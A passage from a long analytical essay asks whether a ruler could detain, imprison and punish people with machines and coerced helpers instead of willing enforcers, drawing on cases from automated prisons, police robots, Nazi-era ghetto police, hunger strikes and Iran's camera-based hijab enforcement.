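Weber imagines a dissident whose car locks its doors and drives her to the police. She doesn't need to be loaded into the car, because she gets in without suspecting anything. Parts of this have happened. In November 2016 Seattle police found a man asleep in a stolen BMW, and BMW employees locked the doors remotely. He woke up and tried to drive off, but officers arrested him before he got far. Some American police forces also leave out "bait cars", which let a dispatcher switch off the engine and, in some models, lock the thief in until officers arrive.

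Nobody seems to have used a driverless car to deliver an unwilling passenger. The nearest case was a malfunction in Arizona in December 2024, when a driverless Waymo taxi taking Mike Johns to the airport drove round and round a car park while he asked a Waymo employee over the phone to stop it. Waymo said the malfunction delayed him by about five minutes.

Johns only wanted to catch his flight, but a passenger on her way to an interrogation would kick out a window, and ordinary side windows break fairly easily. A ruler could fit bars, as prison vans have, but people would see them and not get in, so it is difficult to build a vehicle that people board willingly and that can also hold them.

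A secure vehicle also has to keep its passenger alive. In January 2008 an Aboriginal elder, known publicly as Mr Ward, died of heatstroke after about four hours in the back of a prison van in Western Australia. The air conditioning had failed, and the two guards in the cab didn't check on him properly. A thermometer and a camera would probably have detected the heat and his distress sooner, but somebody would still have had to open the door, give him water and deal with whatever he did next.

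### Robots with hands

Humanoid robots are the obvious answer to these problems, and police forces were using a few by October 2026. In May 2026 the traffic police in Hangzhou put 15 humanoids on duty around West Lake, where they direct pedestrians and cyclists, answer tourists' questions and watch for violations. In *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, Popa (2026) explains that when a robot detects an offence, it sends a record to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. The limits on the robots are partly legal, since Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

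Singapore's home affairs ministry opened a centre for humanoid robots on 30 September 2026 and wants the first robot working alongside officers by 2028. The centre is developing robots to handle dangerous chemicals, examine the scene of an explosion, restock ambulances and search prison cells for contraband, according to CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches*. In The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, a minister also listed yard checks in prisons and said the robots would support officers, not replace them.

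All of these jobs involve handling things, not people. Even the cell search needs dexterous hands and a fine sense of touch, which the centre has yet to explore. A robot that can't yet feel a blade inside a mattress won't find one inside the jacket of a person who is resisting.

Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, told a conference in February 2026 that robots using force or joining high-speed chases are "coming", according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*. But nobody appears to have published a test in which a humanoid robot restrained an adult who was really trying to get away.

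Robots can hurt people. In December 2025 the Chinese company EngineAI released a video of its T800 humanoid kicking the company's chief executive, who was wearing padding, and knocking him down. Holding a person is a different problem. British prison officers train to restrain a violent prisoner in teams of three, one for the head and one for each arm, so they can control him without crushing him. A robot doing this would have to keep its balance while the prisoner struggled, and notice if he stopped breathing. Perhaps the ruler would need three robots working together.

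Progress has been slow even on the easier task of lifting someone who wants help. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN showed Robear, a machine that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, but it never became common in hospitals. James Wright, an anthropologist who studied a Japanese care home, found that staff stopped using a simpler lifting machine after a few days because it was cumbersome and took time they would rather have spent with residents.

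Robots may still learn to make arrests. Robotics is moving quickly, and demand from hospitals and care homes could fund much of the research. But the evidence so far fits the suspicion that arrest will be among the last physical jobs they learn.

### Other people's hands

Until robots can physically handle detainees, a ruler could force other people to do it. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, Israeli soldiers in the West Bank would send a Palestinian to a wanted man's door to tell him to come out, a practice known as the "neighbour procedure". In August 2002 soldiers sent 19-year-old Nidal Abu Mohsen to a house in Tubas where a Hamas member was hiding, and he died in the gunfire.

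The army later required the neighbour's consent and argued that the procedure saved lives. Israel's Supreme Court banned it in 2005. Its president, Aharon Barak, doubted that a resident could freely refuse a request from an armed force. The neighbours in these cases did only the talking, while soldiers with rifles surrounded the house.

In the ghettos of the Second World War, the German occupiers ordered Jewish councils to set up police forces. About 2,000 Jewish policemen took part in the Warsaw round-ups of summer 1942, blocking off streets, searching buildings and leading or dragging people to the trains for the Treblinka death camp. From 22 July to 12 September the Germans deported about 265,000 people, an average of 5,000 a day. In August they demanded that each policeman deliver five people a day, and threatened to take his own family if he fell short.

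The men had first joined for various reasons, including exemption from forced labour, and some took bribes. By that August they were coerced helpers in the full sense. They show that people under a terrible enough threat will seize their neighbours by hand, day after day. No machine in 2026 can seize people in this way.

They did not replace human enforcers, though. SS men and auxiliaries from eastern Europe supervised the round-ups, took a growing part in them and shot people who resisted. The Germans also used hunger, offering bread and jam to anyone who came to the trains voluntarily.

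The promises to the helpers were false. In Otwock, near Warsaw, the policeman Calel Perechodnik brought his wife and small daughter to the assembly square because his superiors had assured him that policemen's families would be safe. The Germans sent both to Treblinka. In September they deported most of the Warsaw policemen too. A helper can foresee this betrayal, because he is useful only while there are people left to catch.

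Under the compliance rule, the neighbour in the earlier example agrees to help unless he puts the chance that the ruler will kill him anyway above five in six.

Some refused even when the threat was immediate. In March 1944 the Germans took the Jewish policemen of the Kovno ghetto, in Lithuania, to a fort and tortured them to learn where people were hiding. They murdered more than 30, including the chief, Moshe Levin, but most of the men told them nothing.

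Warsaw's ghetto police also became much less useful after the deportations. By then, the people still in the ghetto knew that the trains took people to their deaths. When the Germans came to empty the ghetto in April 1943, people fought or hid in bunkers. The Germans needed about 2,000 men and nearly a month to clear it, and they burned it down building by building.

History doesn't show whether drones could take the place of the SS men behind the helpers. The closest evidence comes from the Russian army. In November 2022 the British defence ministry said that Russia had probably begun using "barrier troops", who threaten to shoot their own side's soldiers if they retreat. Captured Russians have since described drones doing this job. In October 2025 the independent Russian outlet Verstka published an investigation into commanders accused of having their own soldiers killed, in some cases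 by drone.

Prisoners and Ukraine both have obvious reasons to say the men were forced to attack. But Russian drones have also struck Russians who were trying to surrender, so the threat is plausible. If the accounts are true, a machine can keep armed men advancing even when they will probably be killed, and their rifles give them little protection against the machine.

A drone pilot can easily check from the air whether someone is walking forward as ordered, but not whether they have searched a prisoner thoroughly. These Russians also have officers beside them. The case therefore shows that fewer human enforcers may be needed, but not that machines can compel people without any.

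A coerced helper can refuse an order just as a policeman can, but faces worse consequences for it. This method therefore still uses human enforcers, but without their consent. That may be enough for a ruler, because a helper acting alone can't mutiny. But to make an arrest, the ruler has to bring several helpers together, and then they can talk to each other.

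## Can a prison run without guards?

Keeping prisoners from escaping takes little labour once they are behind a remotely locked door. Looking after and controlling them takes much more, because they have to eat and wash, they fall ill, fight and hide things, and some try to kill themselves or refuse to come out of their cells.

While George W. Bush was president, the guards' union at the "supermax" in Florence, Colorado, the most secure federal prison in the United States, complained that the prison was understaffed. Voice Media Group's *Understaffing the Supermax* reports the union's claim that the unit housing some of the country's deadliest terrorists had gone up to 24 hours without any guards supervising it. The union wanted more staff, so it had reason to pick the worst case. But if the claim is true, the building alone held these men for up to a day.

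Prison walls mostly delay escapes. In June 2015 two murderers escaped from Clinton prison in northern New York by cutting through the steel walls of their cells with hacksaw blades that a prison employee had smuggled in. Police took three weeks to track them down. A prison without staff would at least have no employees whom prisoners could charm or bribe into helping them.

Remote locks create risks of their own. In June 2013 every cell door in one wing of a Miami jail opened at once, apparently because of a computer fault, and a prisoner jumped from an upper floor to escape men who had come after him. Doors that stay locked in an emergency are worse. More than 350 people died when fire broke out in Comayagua prison, Honduras, in February 2012, many of them behind doors that nobody came to unlock. With remote locks, an operator could have opened those doors from anywhere, but hundreds of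 prisoners would then have been loose in a yard.

Buildings and machines can take over part of every upkeep job:

| Job | What a building or machine can do | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Pass trays through a slot | Cooking, repairs |
| Hygiene | Provide a shower and toilet in the cell | Unblocking drains, washing people who can't wash themselves |
| Illness | Dispense pills, connect a doctor by video | Treating anyone too ill to treat himself |
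| Fights | Keep everyone alone, or detect a fight and spray the room | Separating people, treating injuries |
| Searches | Scan bodies, watch cells | Looking inside things, taking away what turns up |
| Suicide attempts | Raise an alarm | Getting there in time |
| Refusal to leave a cell | Bring most things to the cell | Getting the person out |

Many of the jobs in the right-hand column rarely come up, but somebody has to be close by when they do, so a prison pays people to be there all the time.

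### What one post costs

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays, illness and training are covered. Keeping two officers on duty in a control room at all times therefore takes about ten employees.

The Florence supermax, known as ADX, looks like the closest thing to an automated prison. Each cell in its main units has a concrete bed, a steel sink and toilet, and a shower that turns itself off. The outer door is solid, with a slot that staff can close. Many prisoners have a television that carries classes and religious services. Prisoners hardly ever need to leave their cells, and most spend at least 22 hours a day alone in them.

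ADX had about one staff member for each of its 427 prisoners when inspectors visited in April 2017, according to the D.C. Corrections Information Council's *USP Florence Administrative Maximum Security (ADX) Inspection Report* (2018). That many staff could fill at most 85 posts round the clock, or one for every five prisoners. The number at night must be lower, since psychologists and case managers mostly work by day.

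The prison that most resembles a machine needs about six times as many staff per prisoner as Singapore's prisons, which let prisoners share cells and walk around. Singapore had 5.9 prisoners per member of staff in 2015. The staffing figures may not count exactly the same staff, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap.

Isolation creates much of this work. In an ordinary prison, people walk to meals, queue for their pills and visit the library. At ADX, staff have to deliver these things to prisoners or escort prisoners to them. They bring medication to the cells three times a day. Medical staff can see eight to 12 patients a day in the housing units, but only three if officers have to take them to the medical centre. When inspectors returned to interview prisoners in 2023, two officers and a lieutenant accompanied each man to his interview, according to the D.C. Corrections Information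 Council's *USP & ADX Florence Report on Findings and Recommendations* (2023).

Emergencies take even more people. In the year to February 2017, ADX recorded 47 uses of force, 73 of chemicals and 96 of restraints. Even a prisoner tied to his bed by the wrists and ankles needs regular checks. An officer has to look at him every 15 minutes, and a lieutenant has to go in and check each restraint every two hours. Medical staff come every four hours, and mental health staff at least once a day.

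One prisoner told the inspectors that staff get a man out of his cell by turning off the ventilation, filling the cell with tear gas and shooting him with rubber bullets. Machines could do all of that, but a person would still have to go in and bring him out.

Isolation probably also produces some of the emergencies. Of the 89 prisoners ADX had assigned to its Control Unit, 18 had a diagnosed mental health problem, and the inspectors' psychologist thought the staff were missing other cases. It's hard to know how many were ill before they came, since almost all were sent to ADX because of trouble in other prisons.

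Even ADX relies on willing prisoners. Men from the low-security camp next door supply cleaning and maintenance labour for the whole complex.

Florence has had trouble finding staff. Colorado's two senators, Bennet and Hickenlooper (2021), wrote that the complex, which includes ADX and three other prisons, was at least 136 officers short. By the rule of five, that many officers would fill about 27 posts round the clock. Florence spent more than $6.1 million on officers' overtime in the 2022 financial year, when it had budgeted $3.8 million, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2022).

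The rest of the federal system has similar problems, which the Congressional Research Service's *Correctional Officer Staffing in Federal Prisons* (2026) calls acute. ProPublica reports that overtime cost the system more than $387 million in 2025. Nurses and teachers often fill in as guards, according to Federal News Network's *House Democrats pressure Bureau of Prisons leadership on staffing crisis* (2026). When prisons lack staff, they also lock everyone in their cells, which Raskin and McBath (2026), two members of Congress, say has raised tension among prisoners. If machines could already do an officer's job, a prison system this short of staff should be eager to buy them, although public agencies are slow to buy new technology and unions may resist it.

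A ruler who rebuilt ADX with today's machines and cared little about the prisoners would need far fewer people than the federal government does. Machines would deliver the trays, video would replace visits and court hearings, and prisoners would leave their cells only if they were dying. The ruler might still want two people in the control room, five to enter a cell together and one with medical training. Filling these eight posts would take 40 people for 427 prisoners, about a tenth of the present staff. This is a guess about a prison nobody has built, but it suggests that machines could replace most of a prison's staff, and that those left would mostly be armed human enforcers, the people the ruler wants to do without.

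### Singapore's "Prisons Without Guards"

Singapore has gone further than most countries in trying to automate its prisons. "We envisage a future where we can run a prison without guards," its prison chief, Soh Wai Wah, said in GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards*. He called the phrase deliberately "provocative" and said he did not plan to cut staff. He expected trouble recruiting because Singapore's population is ageing, and he wanted officers to spend less time on patrol and more on rehabilitating prisoners.

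The pilot began in October 2017 at a refurbished women's prison, Institution A4. Singapore Prison Service records describe full camera coverage, body scanners, software that screens prisoners' letters, and prisoners walking to activities without an escort. At another institution, prisoners tried kiosks where they could buy snacks by scanning a wrist tag, which saved officers from collecting orders and handing out biscuits.

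Individually, the savings in staff time look small. Mokhtar's *New tech system to detect prison fights* describes a roll call by face recognition, with prisoners looking into a camera beside the cell gate. Roll call used to take three officers up to half an hour, three times a day. Cutting it to ten minutes saves about three hours of work a day, less than half of one officer's shift.

The same article describes Avatar, software designed to detect the fast, erratic movements of a fight. In 2018 it was on trial in a single cell, and its developers were still training it to tell fighting from exercise. Officers in a control room check whether its alarms are real, according to Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*, and officers still have to break up any fight.

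By the end of 2025, Singapore had piloted this kind of software in only two institutions and planned to expand it from 2028. The cameras in its prisons were much better at preventing escapes than assaults. Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* reports no escapes in three years, from prisons holding 8,886 people at the end of 2025, but assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 prisoners in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025. The service attributes the rise to an influx of young prisoners and people awaiting trial.

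On 3 September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service introduced PROTECT, a robot that patrols set routes on its own and sends live video to a control room. Officers can give orders through it and, if prisoners ignore them, remotely set off a loud acoustic device, a dazzling light or an irritant spray (Singapore Prison Service, 2026). The robot lets officers act before they enter the area, but they remain responsible for everything that follows.

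It's difficult to tell whether any of this has reduced the need for staff. Singapore Prison Service's *Inmate to Prison Staff Ratio* (2016) gives 7.5 prisoners per member of staff in 2006 and 5.9 in 2015, so the ratio was already falling before the programme began. This may be mainly because Singapore's prison population has fallen, from around 17,000 in the early 2000s to around 10,000. The series stops in 2018, only a year after the pilot started, which is too early to show an effect.

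### Hong Kong's smart prisons

Hong Kong faced a similar shortage. The South China Morning Post's *Robot warders check on inmates as Hong Kong tests ‘smart prison’ devices* describes overworked staff, many of whom were quitting, and a prison chief who complained that officers counted prisoners by hand without knowing who was who. He planned to test robot warders, tracking wristbands and facial-recognition cameras.

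The perimeter has been the easiest part to automate. At Tong Fuk prison a drone takes off from its own dock, flies a set route, looks for damaged fences and objects on roofs, and returns to recharge. *Automated Beyond Visual Line of Sight Drone System Transforms Prison Patrol Practices*, by the EMSD, the government department that helped develop the drone, says such flights will gradually replace some foot patrols. Hong Kong plans to install a newer version at six maximum-security prisons.

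People still do most of the work inside prisons. Hong Kong's *Correctional Services Department Annual Review 2025* lists 12,688 search operations that year, or about 35 a day, for an average of 10,315 prisoners. Officers seized suspected drugs only five times, each time from a new arrival who had hidden them inside the body, where a scanner may find them but can't retrieve them.

The saving in officers is clearer in medical care. Hong Kong's prisoners had 1,134 video consultations in 2025, up from 693 the year before, and most of these presumably spared officers a trip to hospital. The department also has a separate team that it sends to prisons for fights and assaults on staff, and this team had only five operations all year. A ruler could share one such team among several prisons if he accepted that it would sometimes arrive too late.

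Both governments want decent conditions and lower reoffending, not the fewest possible guards, and they use the hours they save for counselling. Their experience is therefore better evidence of which jobs still need people than of how few people a harsher regime could manage with.

### When the officers walked out

On 17 February 2025 officers at two New York state prisons went on strike without their union's approval. They were protesting against staff shortages, forced overtime and a state law that restricted solitary confinement. The strike spread to nearly all of the state's 42 prisons and lasted 22 days. Governor Kathy Hochul sent in thousands of National Guard soldiers, and the state later fired more than 2,000 officers who had refused to return.

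No wave of escapes followed, but conditions quickly got worse. Prisoners spent most of the day locked in, visits stopped, and prisoners and their lawyers described cold or missing meals and missed medication. Several prisoners died during the strike, and their families and lawyers blamed some of these deaths on poor medical care.

Messiah Nantwi, aged 22, died on 1 March after guards who had stayed at Mid-State prison beat him, according to prosecutors. They charged ten officers, two of them with murder. A prison without guards would not have this danger.

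New York's prisons never ran without people during the strike. Supervisors and some officers kept working, and soldiers filled in for missing staff. The state still had soldiers in its prisons months after the strike ended.

The New Orleans jail came closer to running without guards when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. It held more than 6,000 people. Prisoners and some deputies later told the American Civil Liberties Union that staff had abandoned parts of the building, leaving people locked in the dark without food or drinking water as floodwater rose. Some broke windows or forced their way out of their cells. The sheriff denied that his staff had abandoned anyone, and officers evacuated the jail within days. If the prisoners' account is right, the locks still held people for a time after staff had left and food and water had run out.

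### Why guards need prisoners

A normal prison depends on its prisoners' cooperation as well as its staff. The sociologist Gresham Sykes explained why in *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of New Jersey's maximum-security prison at Trenton. The guards had total power on paper, but the prisoners felt no duty to obey, and beating people is a poor way to get hundreds of them to work, wash and go to dinner on time. Punishment meant little to men who had already lost nearly everything. Rewards were weak too, because the prison gave men most of their privileges on arrival.

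A guard's superiors judged him by how quiet his cellblock was, and he knew that prisoners might take him hostage in a riot. So he overlooked small offences in return for their cooperation. Sykes called the guards' ability to force compliance in everyday matters "something of an illusion". He also thought that the prisoners who benefited from these bargains helped keep the others calm, and that a crackdown that ended the bargains led to the 1952 riots at Trenton.

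Machines would remove some of the pressure to overlook small offences, since a camera can't be taken hostage and doesn't need a quiet shift. But if software punished every small offence, the jailer would have no leniency to offer in return for cooperation, which on Sykes's account makes trouble more likely.

His argument assumes that the people running a prison want prisoners to do things. At ADX, staff do the work and require almost nothing of prisoners, so they can manage without the prisoners' goodwill. A ruler who wants to depend little on his prisoners will therefore find it hard to employ few staff, because the fewer he has, the more work he must either get from prisoners or leave undone.

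### Prisons that prisoners run

In *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), the political economist David Skarbek argues that prisoners create their own rules and enforcement where the authorities fail to provide order. Gossip and shunning may be enough in small prisons, where everyone knows everyone, but gangs tend to enforce the rules in large ones, where prisoners often don't know each other's reputations. His earlier book, *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), explains the rise of California's prison gangs in the same way.

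San Pedro prison in La Paz, Bolivia, is a well-known example of a prison where the guards mostly stay at the gate. Inside, prisoners buy or rent their cells, elect delegates for each section, and run shops and restaurants. Wives and children have lived there with them. The prisoners can provide most of the upkeep only because money, food and visitors come in from the city. This access would defeat the purpose of a ruler who wanted to silence an organiser, because she could still speak to visitors.

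Prisoners who govern themselves can also threaten the government. Prisoners in the Brazilian state of São Paulo founded the PCC gang in 1993, the year after police killed 111 men in the Carandiru prison. In May 2006 the PCC coordinated rebellions in more than 70 prisons while gunmen attacked police across the state.

Brazil also has the gentlest version, the APAC prison. Catholic volunteers led by a lawyer, Mário Ottoboni, started the first one in 1972. APAC prisons have no armed guards. Prisoners keep the keys, cook, clean and discipline each other, with help from a small staff and volunteers. Supporters claim that far fewer APAC prisoners reoffend, but these claims are hard to assess because APAC takes only people who ask to come and accept its rules. APAC works without guards partly because a man who breaks those rules can be sent back to an ordinary Brazilian prison, which has guards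 and is often violent and very overcrowded.

Arkansas used prisoners in a much harsher way. In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court described the Cummins prison farm of the 1960s, which held about 1,000 men and had only eight guards who were not convicts. By the rule of five, eight guards aren't enough to fill two posts round the clock. Only two were on duty at night. Armed prisoners called "trusties" guarded the other prisoners and abused them badly.

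The Cummins prison ran for years with almost no paid guards. Armed prisoners, called trusties, outnumbered them many times over but didn't take over the prison, because they lived far better than the other prisoners and the state's police and army could have retaken it. A ruler without police or soldiers would need machines to provide that outside force.

The Nazi concentration camps combined privilege with terror. The SS appointed prisoners as kapos, who supervised work, and as block elders, who ran the barracks, took roll calls and handed out food. Heinrich Himmler told a group of generals in June 1944 that a kapo who displeased the SS lost his post and went back to sleep among the men he had mistreated, who would kill him on the first night. The SS therefore had to do little to punish him.

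The SS didn't entirely control these men. At Buchenwald, communist prisoners gained important posts and used them to take some people's names off lists for deadly transports, often at the expense of others. The SS also still needed guards. In January 1945 it had about 40,000 for more than 700,000 prisoners, or roughly one for every 17. Even this system, one of the most murderous in history, had only about three times as many prisoners per guard as Singapore's.

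However, many of the SS guards manned watchtowers and marched prisoners to work, and machines could do much of this. A drone can watch a fence and shoot, and Hong Kong already uses unarmed drones to check its fences. With today's technology, the closest a ruler could come to a prison without guards is probably to use machines outside and prisoner-functionaries inside. He would have to trust people who hate him, as he would with coerced helpers who make arrests, but the prisoner-functionaries are already behind a fence.

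### Hunger strikes

A prisoner who refuses food threatens to die when the jailer would rather keep him alive. The jailer can break a hunger strike by force, but this takes many staff. In 2013, more than 100 of the 166 detainees at Guantánamo Bay refused to eat. The US military strapped more than 40 of them into restraint chairs and fed them through tubes in their noses, and it sent about 40 extra medical staff to help. No known machine can restrain and tube-feed someone who resists.

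Isolation doesn't prevent hunger strikes either. In July 2013, men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay organised a strike, largely over the conditions in such units, and about 30,000 California prisoners refused meals. The strike lasted two months, and a legal settlement in 2015 greatly restricted the state's use of indefinite isolation.

A jailer that can't physically force-feed a hunger striker can keep offering food, give in, or let the striker die. In 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government let ten Irish republican prisoners die in Northern Ireland who were on hunger strike to be treated as political prisoners. Voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to Parliament during his strike, and about 100,000 people attended his funeral. The government didn't formally give in, but letting the prisoners die made their movement much stronger.

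Turkey's government tolerated more deaths. In 2000 left-wing prisoners began a fast against new prisons that would hold them in small cells instead of large dormitories. Soldiers stormed the old prisons that December, killing about 30 prisoners. Others kept fasting, some for more than a year with the help of sugar and vitamins. By the time the protest ended in 2007, more than 100 people had died, including those the soldiers killed. The government kept the small cells and conceded little more than a few hours of company a week, but it needed soldiers to prevail.

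A ruler who controls the news could withstand a hunger strike better than either government, because a strike works mainly through its effect on people outside the prison. He could let strikers die without telling anyone. But a prisoner who has information he needs can still starve to death without revealing it.

### If the ruler doesn't care who dies

A ruler who doesn't mind prisoners dying can skip most of the work of looking after them, including suicide watch, response teams and care for the sick. The Confederate army ran something like this at Andersonville, Georgia, in 1864 and 1865. The guards mostly stayed on top of the stockade and shot anyone who crossed a low rail inside it, which the prisoners called the "dead line". A drone could make the same deterrent threat just as well.

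About 45,000 captured Union soldiers passed through Andersonville, and nearly 13,000 died, mostly of disease and hunger. A gang robbed and murdered fellow prisoners until July 1864, when other prisoners tried its leaders with the commandant's permission and hanged six. Skarbek treats the camp as a case where neither officials nor prisoners provided much order. Even there, prisoners had to carry out the dead and someone had to deliver the food.

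A prison like this gives a ruler little that he couldn't get by killing people in their homes. His best reason to keep one would be that people report to it when ordered, so he doesn't have to hunt them down.

People may stop reporting to prison if they learn that prisoners often die there. For example, a person might think she has an even chance of getting away (*p* = 0.5) and a one-in-ten chance of suffering the punishment even if she reports (*q* = 0.1), and might rate the harm of a tolerable prison at 30 and of death at 100. Under the rule for compliance, she reports, because her expected harm is 37 if she reports and 50 if she refuses. The expected harm of reporting rises with the death rate in prison, and she stops reporting once she learns that the rate is above about one in five, as it was at Andersonville, where nearly three in ten prisoners died.

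Someone with no way to escape would still report to a deadly prison, like the men trapped in a dugout, so a ruler could run one only if hardly anyone could hide from him. He could also lie about the death rate, as the Germans did about Treblinka, until people noticed that nobody came back.

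## Can punishment replace capture?

A ruler who can't run prisons without guards could try to manage without prisons. He could punish people where they are, by shutting them out of services, confining them to their homes or killing them. Each penalty does some of the work of custody:

| Purpose of custody | Exclusion and fines | Home confinement | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put someone out of action | Slows them down | Keeps them indoors, but they can still talk | Yes |
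| Frighten others | If they have something to lose | Yes | Yes, though it may enrage them |
| Interrogation | Only remotely | Only remotely, without isolation | Impossible |
| Forced labour | Very little | Only work they can do at home | Impossible |
| Hostage-taking | No | Weakly | Impossible |
| Removal without a martyr | Yes | Mostly | No |

### Shutting people out

Since 2013 China's Supreme People's Court has published a national list of people who have disobeyed a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains. Buyers have to give an identity number, so the booking system can refuse anyone on the list without an officer taking part.

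By the end of 2018, according to official figures, the system had refused plane tickets 17.5 million times and train tickets 5.5 million times. Officials also said that about 3.5 million people and companies had met their obligations under this pressure. The ticket figures count refusals, so the same person may be counted many times, and nobody knows how many of the 3.5 million would have met their obligations anyway.

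The ban works well against debtors, since many of them need to travel and can get off the list by paying. But courts have also used it against a critic. In 2017 Liu Hu, a journalist who had written about official corruption, found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case.

Chinese courts can also detain a defaulter on the list for up to 15 days, and someone who could pay but refuses may go to prison. The police are quicker to send officers after petitioners, who travel to higher authorities to complain about local officials. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), a study of digital surveillance in Chinese counties, describes a system that alerts the local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. The police then send officers to stop the journey, presumably because a petitioner who was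 refused a ticket could still get a lift.

Canada's government tried freezing bank accounts in February 2022, when truck drivers and other opponents of pandemic rules had blocked the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. This put financial pressure on protesters, and some may have left because of it. But police still had to clear the streets, and they arrested nearly 200 people.

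Freezing bank accounts can punish someone the police can't arrest. In December 2020 Ted Hui, a former Hong Kong legislator facing charges over his part in protests, announced that he was going into exile. He said that banks then froze his accounts and his family's. The freeze hurt him, but he didn't return to Hong Kong.

Exclusion therefore slows opposition and makes it more expensive, but does not stop it. An organiser without a bank account can live on her friends' money until the ruler starts punishing the friends too, which gives him more people to target.

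### Iran's text messages

Iran's rulers have gone further than most in trying to punish an offence remotely instead of by arrest. Until 2022 the morality police stopped women in the street for wearing the headscarf, or hijab, improperly, and took some into custody. On 13 September 2022 they detained Mahsa Amini, aged 22, who died three days later. Officials blamed natural causes, but a UN-mandated investigation concluded that violence in custody had killed her. Gulf News' *Iran’s women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* cites UN reports that security forces killed more than 550 protesters in the uprising that followed. After that, the government had a strong reason to find a way to punish women without arresting them.

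In April 2023 Iranian police began using cameras to find unveiled women in cars. According to police figures gathered by Amnesty International, in the first two months they sent almost a million warnings by text message, ordered owners to keep about 133,000 cars off the road for a set time, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. That is about one confiscation for every 500 warnings.

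A UN fact-finding mission described a larger system in Iran in March 2025. Police and vetted members of the public use an app called Nazer to report an unveiled woman in a vehicle by entering the place, time and number plate. The registered owner immediately gets a text message threatening to impound the vehicle, according to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. An update in September 2024 extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, reports that the authorities also used drones to look for uncovered women in Tehran and southern Iran, and installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

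Because the message goes to the car's owner, a taxi driver could lose his car over a passenger's uncovered hair, which gives him a reason to enforce the dress code himself. This makes him a mild example of the coerced helper. Dawn's *Iran using tech to enforce women’s dress code, claims UN report* quotes the UN mission's term for the state's enlistment of businesses and private individuals, "state-sponsored vigilantism".

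Officers still had to seize the cars. In July 2024 police in northern Iran shot and paralysed Arezoo Badri as she drove. Activists said the police were trying to stop her because of an order to impound her car over the hijab rules. Police had also brought back street patrols that April as the government tightened enforcement, so the cameras had not replaced them.

Later that year the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, halted a law that would have increased penalties and surveillance. Enforcement then weakened, especially after Iran went to war with the United States and Israel. By June 2026 the patrols had largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair was common, Najibullah and Kaviani report in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*. In September AP's *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law* described women in crop tops at Tehran's pavement cafés.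 Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said the authorities couldn't take on the issue as they should "because of wartime conditions". The new head of the Basij, a state militia, told his commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion, AP adds.

The state still punished some people. Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* cites a human rights group as saying that the authorities closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran on one day in July 2026 for not enforcing the hijab. In June a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes and a two-year ban on leaving the country, over a concert she streamed with her hair uncovered. Fakti.bg's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads* reports that some women say clinics and banks have turned them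 away.

Arrests also continued. In May 2026 Iran International received messages about renewed patrols in Isfahan, Rasht and Anzali. AFP's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom* reports that the authorities arrested several people in central Tehran for promoting "the abandonment of the hijab", after the head of the judiciary called for action.

The remote penalties worked better on businesses than on women. A shopkeeper in central Tehran told AFP that she sells crop tops but keeps long coats in the window to avoid trouble. Her shop has a fixed address and the state can close it, whereas a woman on foot has no number plate or licence at stake.

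The war makes it hard to say how the system would have done in calmer times. Still, the authorities could find plenty of offenders but were afraid to punish so many of them. Women had also seen each other go unpunished, so each new warning meant less. Enforcing the rules without arrests prevented the kind of street confrontation that had set off the 2022 protests, but Iran's leaders still feared that a crackdown would start new protests.

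### The home as a prison

Confining people to their homes avoids most of the work that a prison needs staff for, since prisoners or their families cook, clean and call a doctor. It also relies on the easier kind of threat, which keeps people where they are.

Governments mostly do this with ankle tags. The simpler kind sends a radio signal to a box in the home, which alerts a monitoring centre if the wearer goes out of range during curfew hours. A GPS tag records where the wearer goes. Phones can be used in much the same way. American immigration officials use an app called SmartLINK, which has people take a selfie, compares it with a stored photograph and records the phone's location.

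Tagged people stay at home because they expect somebody to come if they leave.

Most people confined at home do stay there. In the pandemic the US prison service sent more than 11,000 federal prisoners home to finish their sentences. By August 2022 it had brought back 442 of them, about 4 percent, and only 17 of the 11,000 had committed new crimes. But it had picked people who seemed unlikely to cause trouble, many of them old or ill. Florida provides a better test. William Bales and colleagues (2010) compared about 5,000 medium- and high-risk offenders on electronic tags there with a much larger group under ordinary supervision. The tagged offenders were 31 percent less likely to fail, for example by breaking the rules or committing a new crime.

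These programmes depend on what happens after a breach. In February 2017 James Wright, a Scottish prisoner on early release, removed his tag. Police failed to find him, and nearly six months later he stabbed a stranger, Craig McClelland, to death. The operation to recapture Felix Delarosa, the Texan parolee who had tampered with his monitor, involved a sniper, a bomb squad and a SWAT team.

Taiwan's pandemic quarantine shows how well home confinement can work when officers respond at once. The government tracked the phones of people in quarantine through mobile phone masts, and officials rang them to check that they hadn't left the phone at home. Milo Hsieh, a student, reported that within about an hour of his battery running out early one morning, four local offices had called him and the police had sent a patrol to look for him. By late 2020 about 340,000 people had gone through quarantine,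 and the authorities had fined fewer than 1,000 of them.

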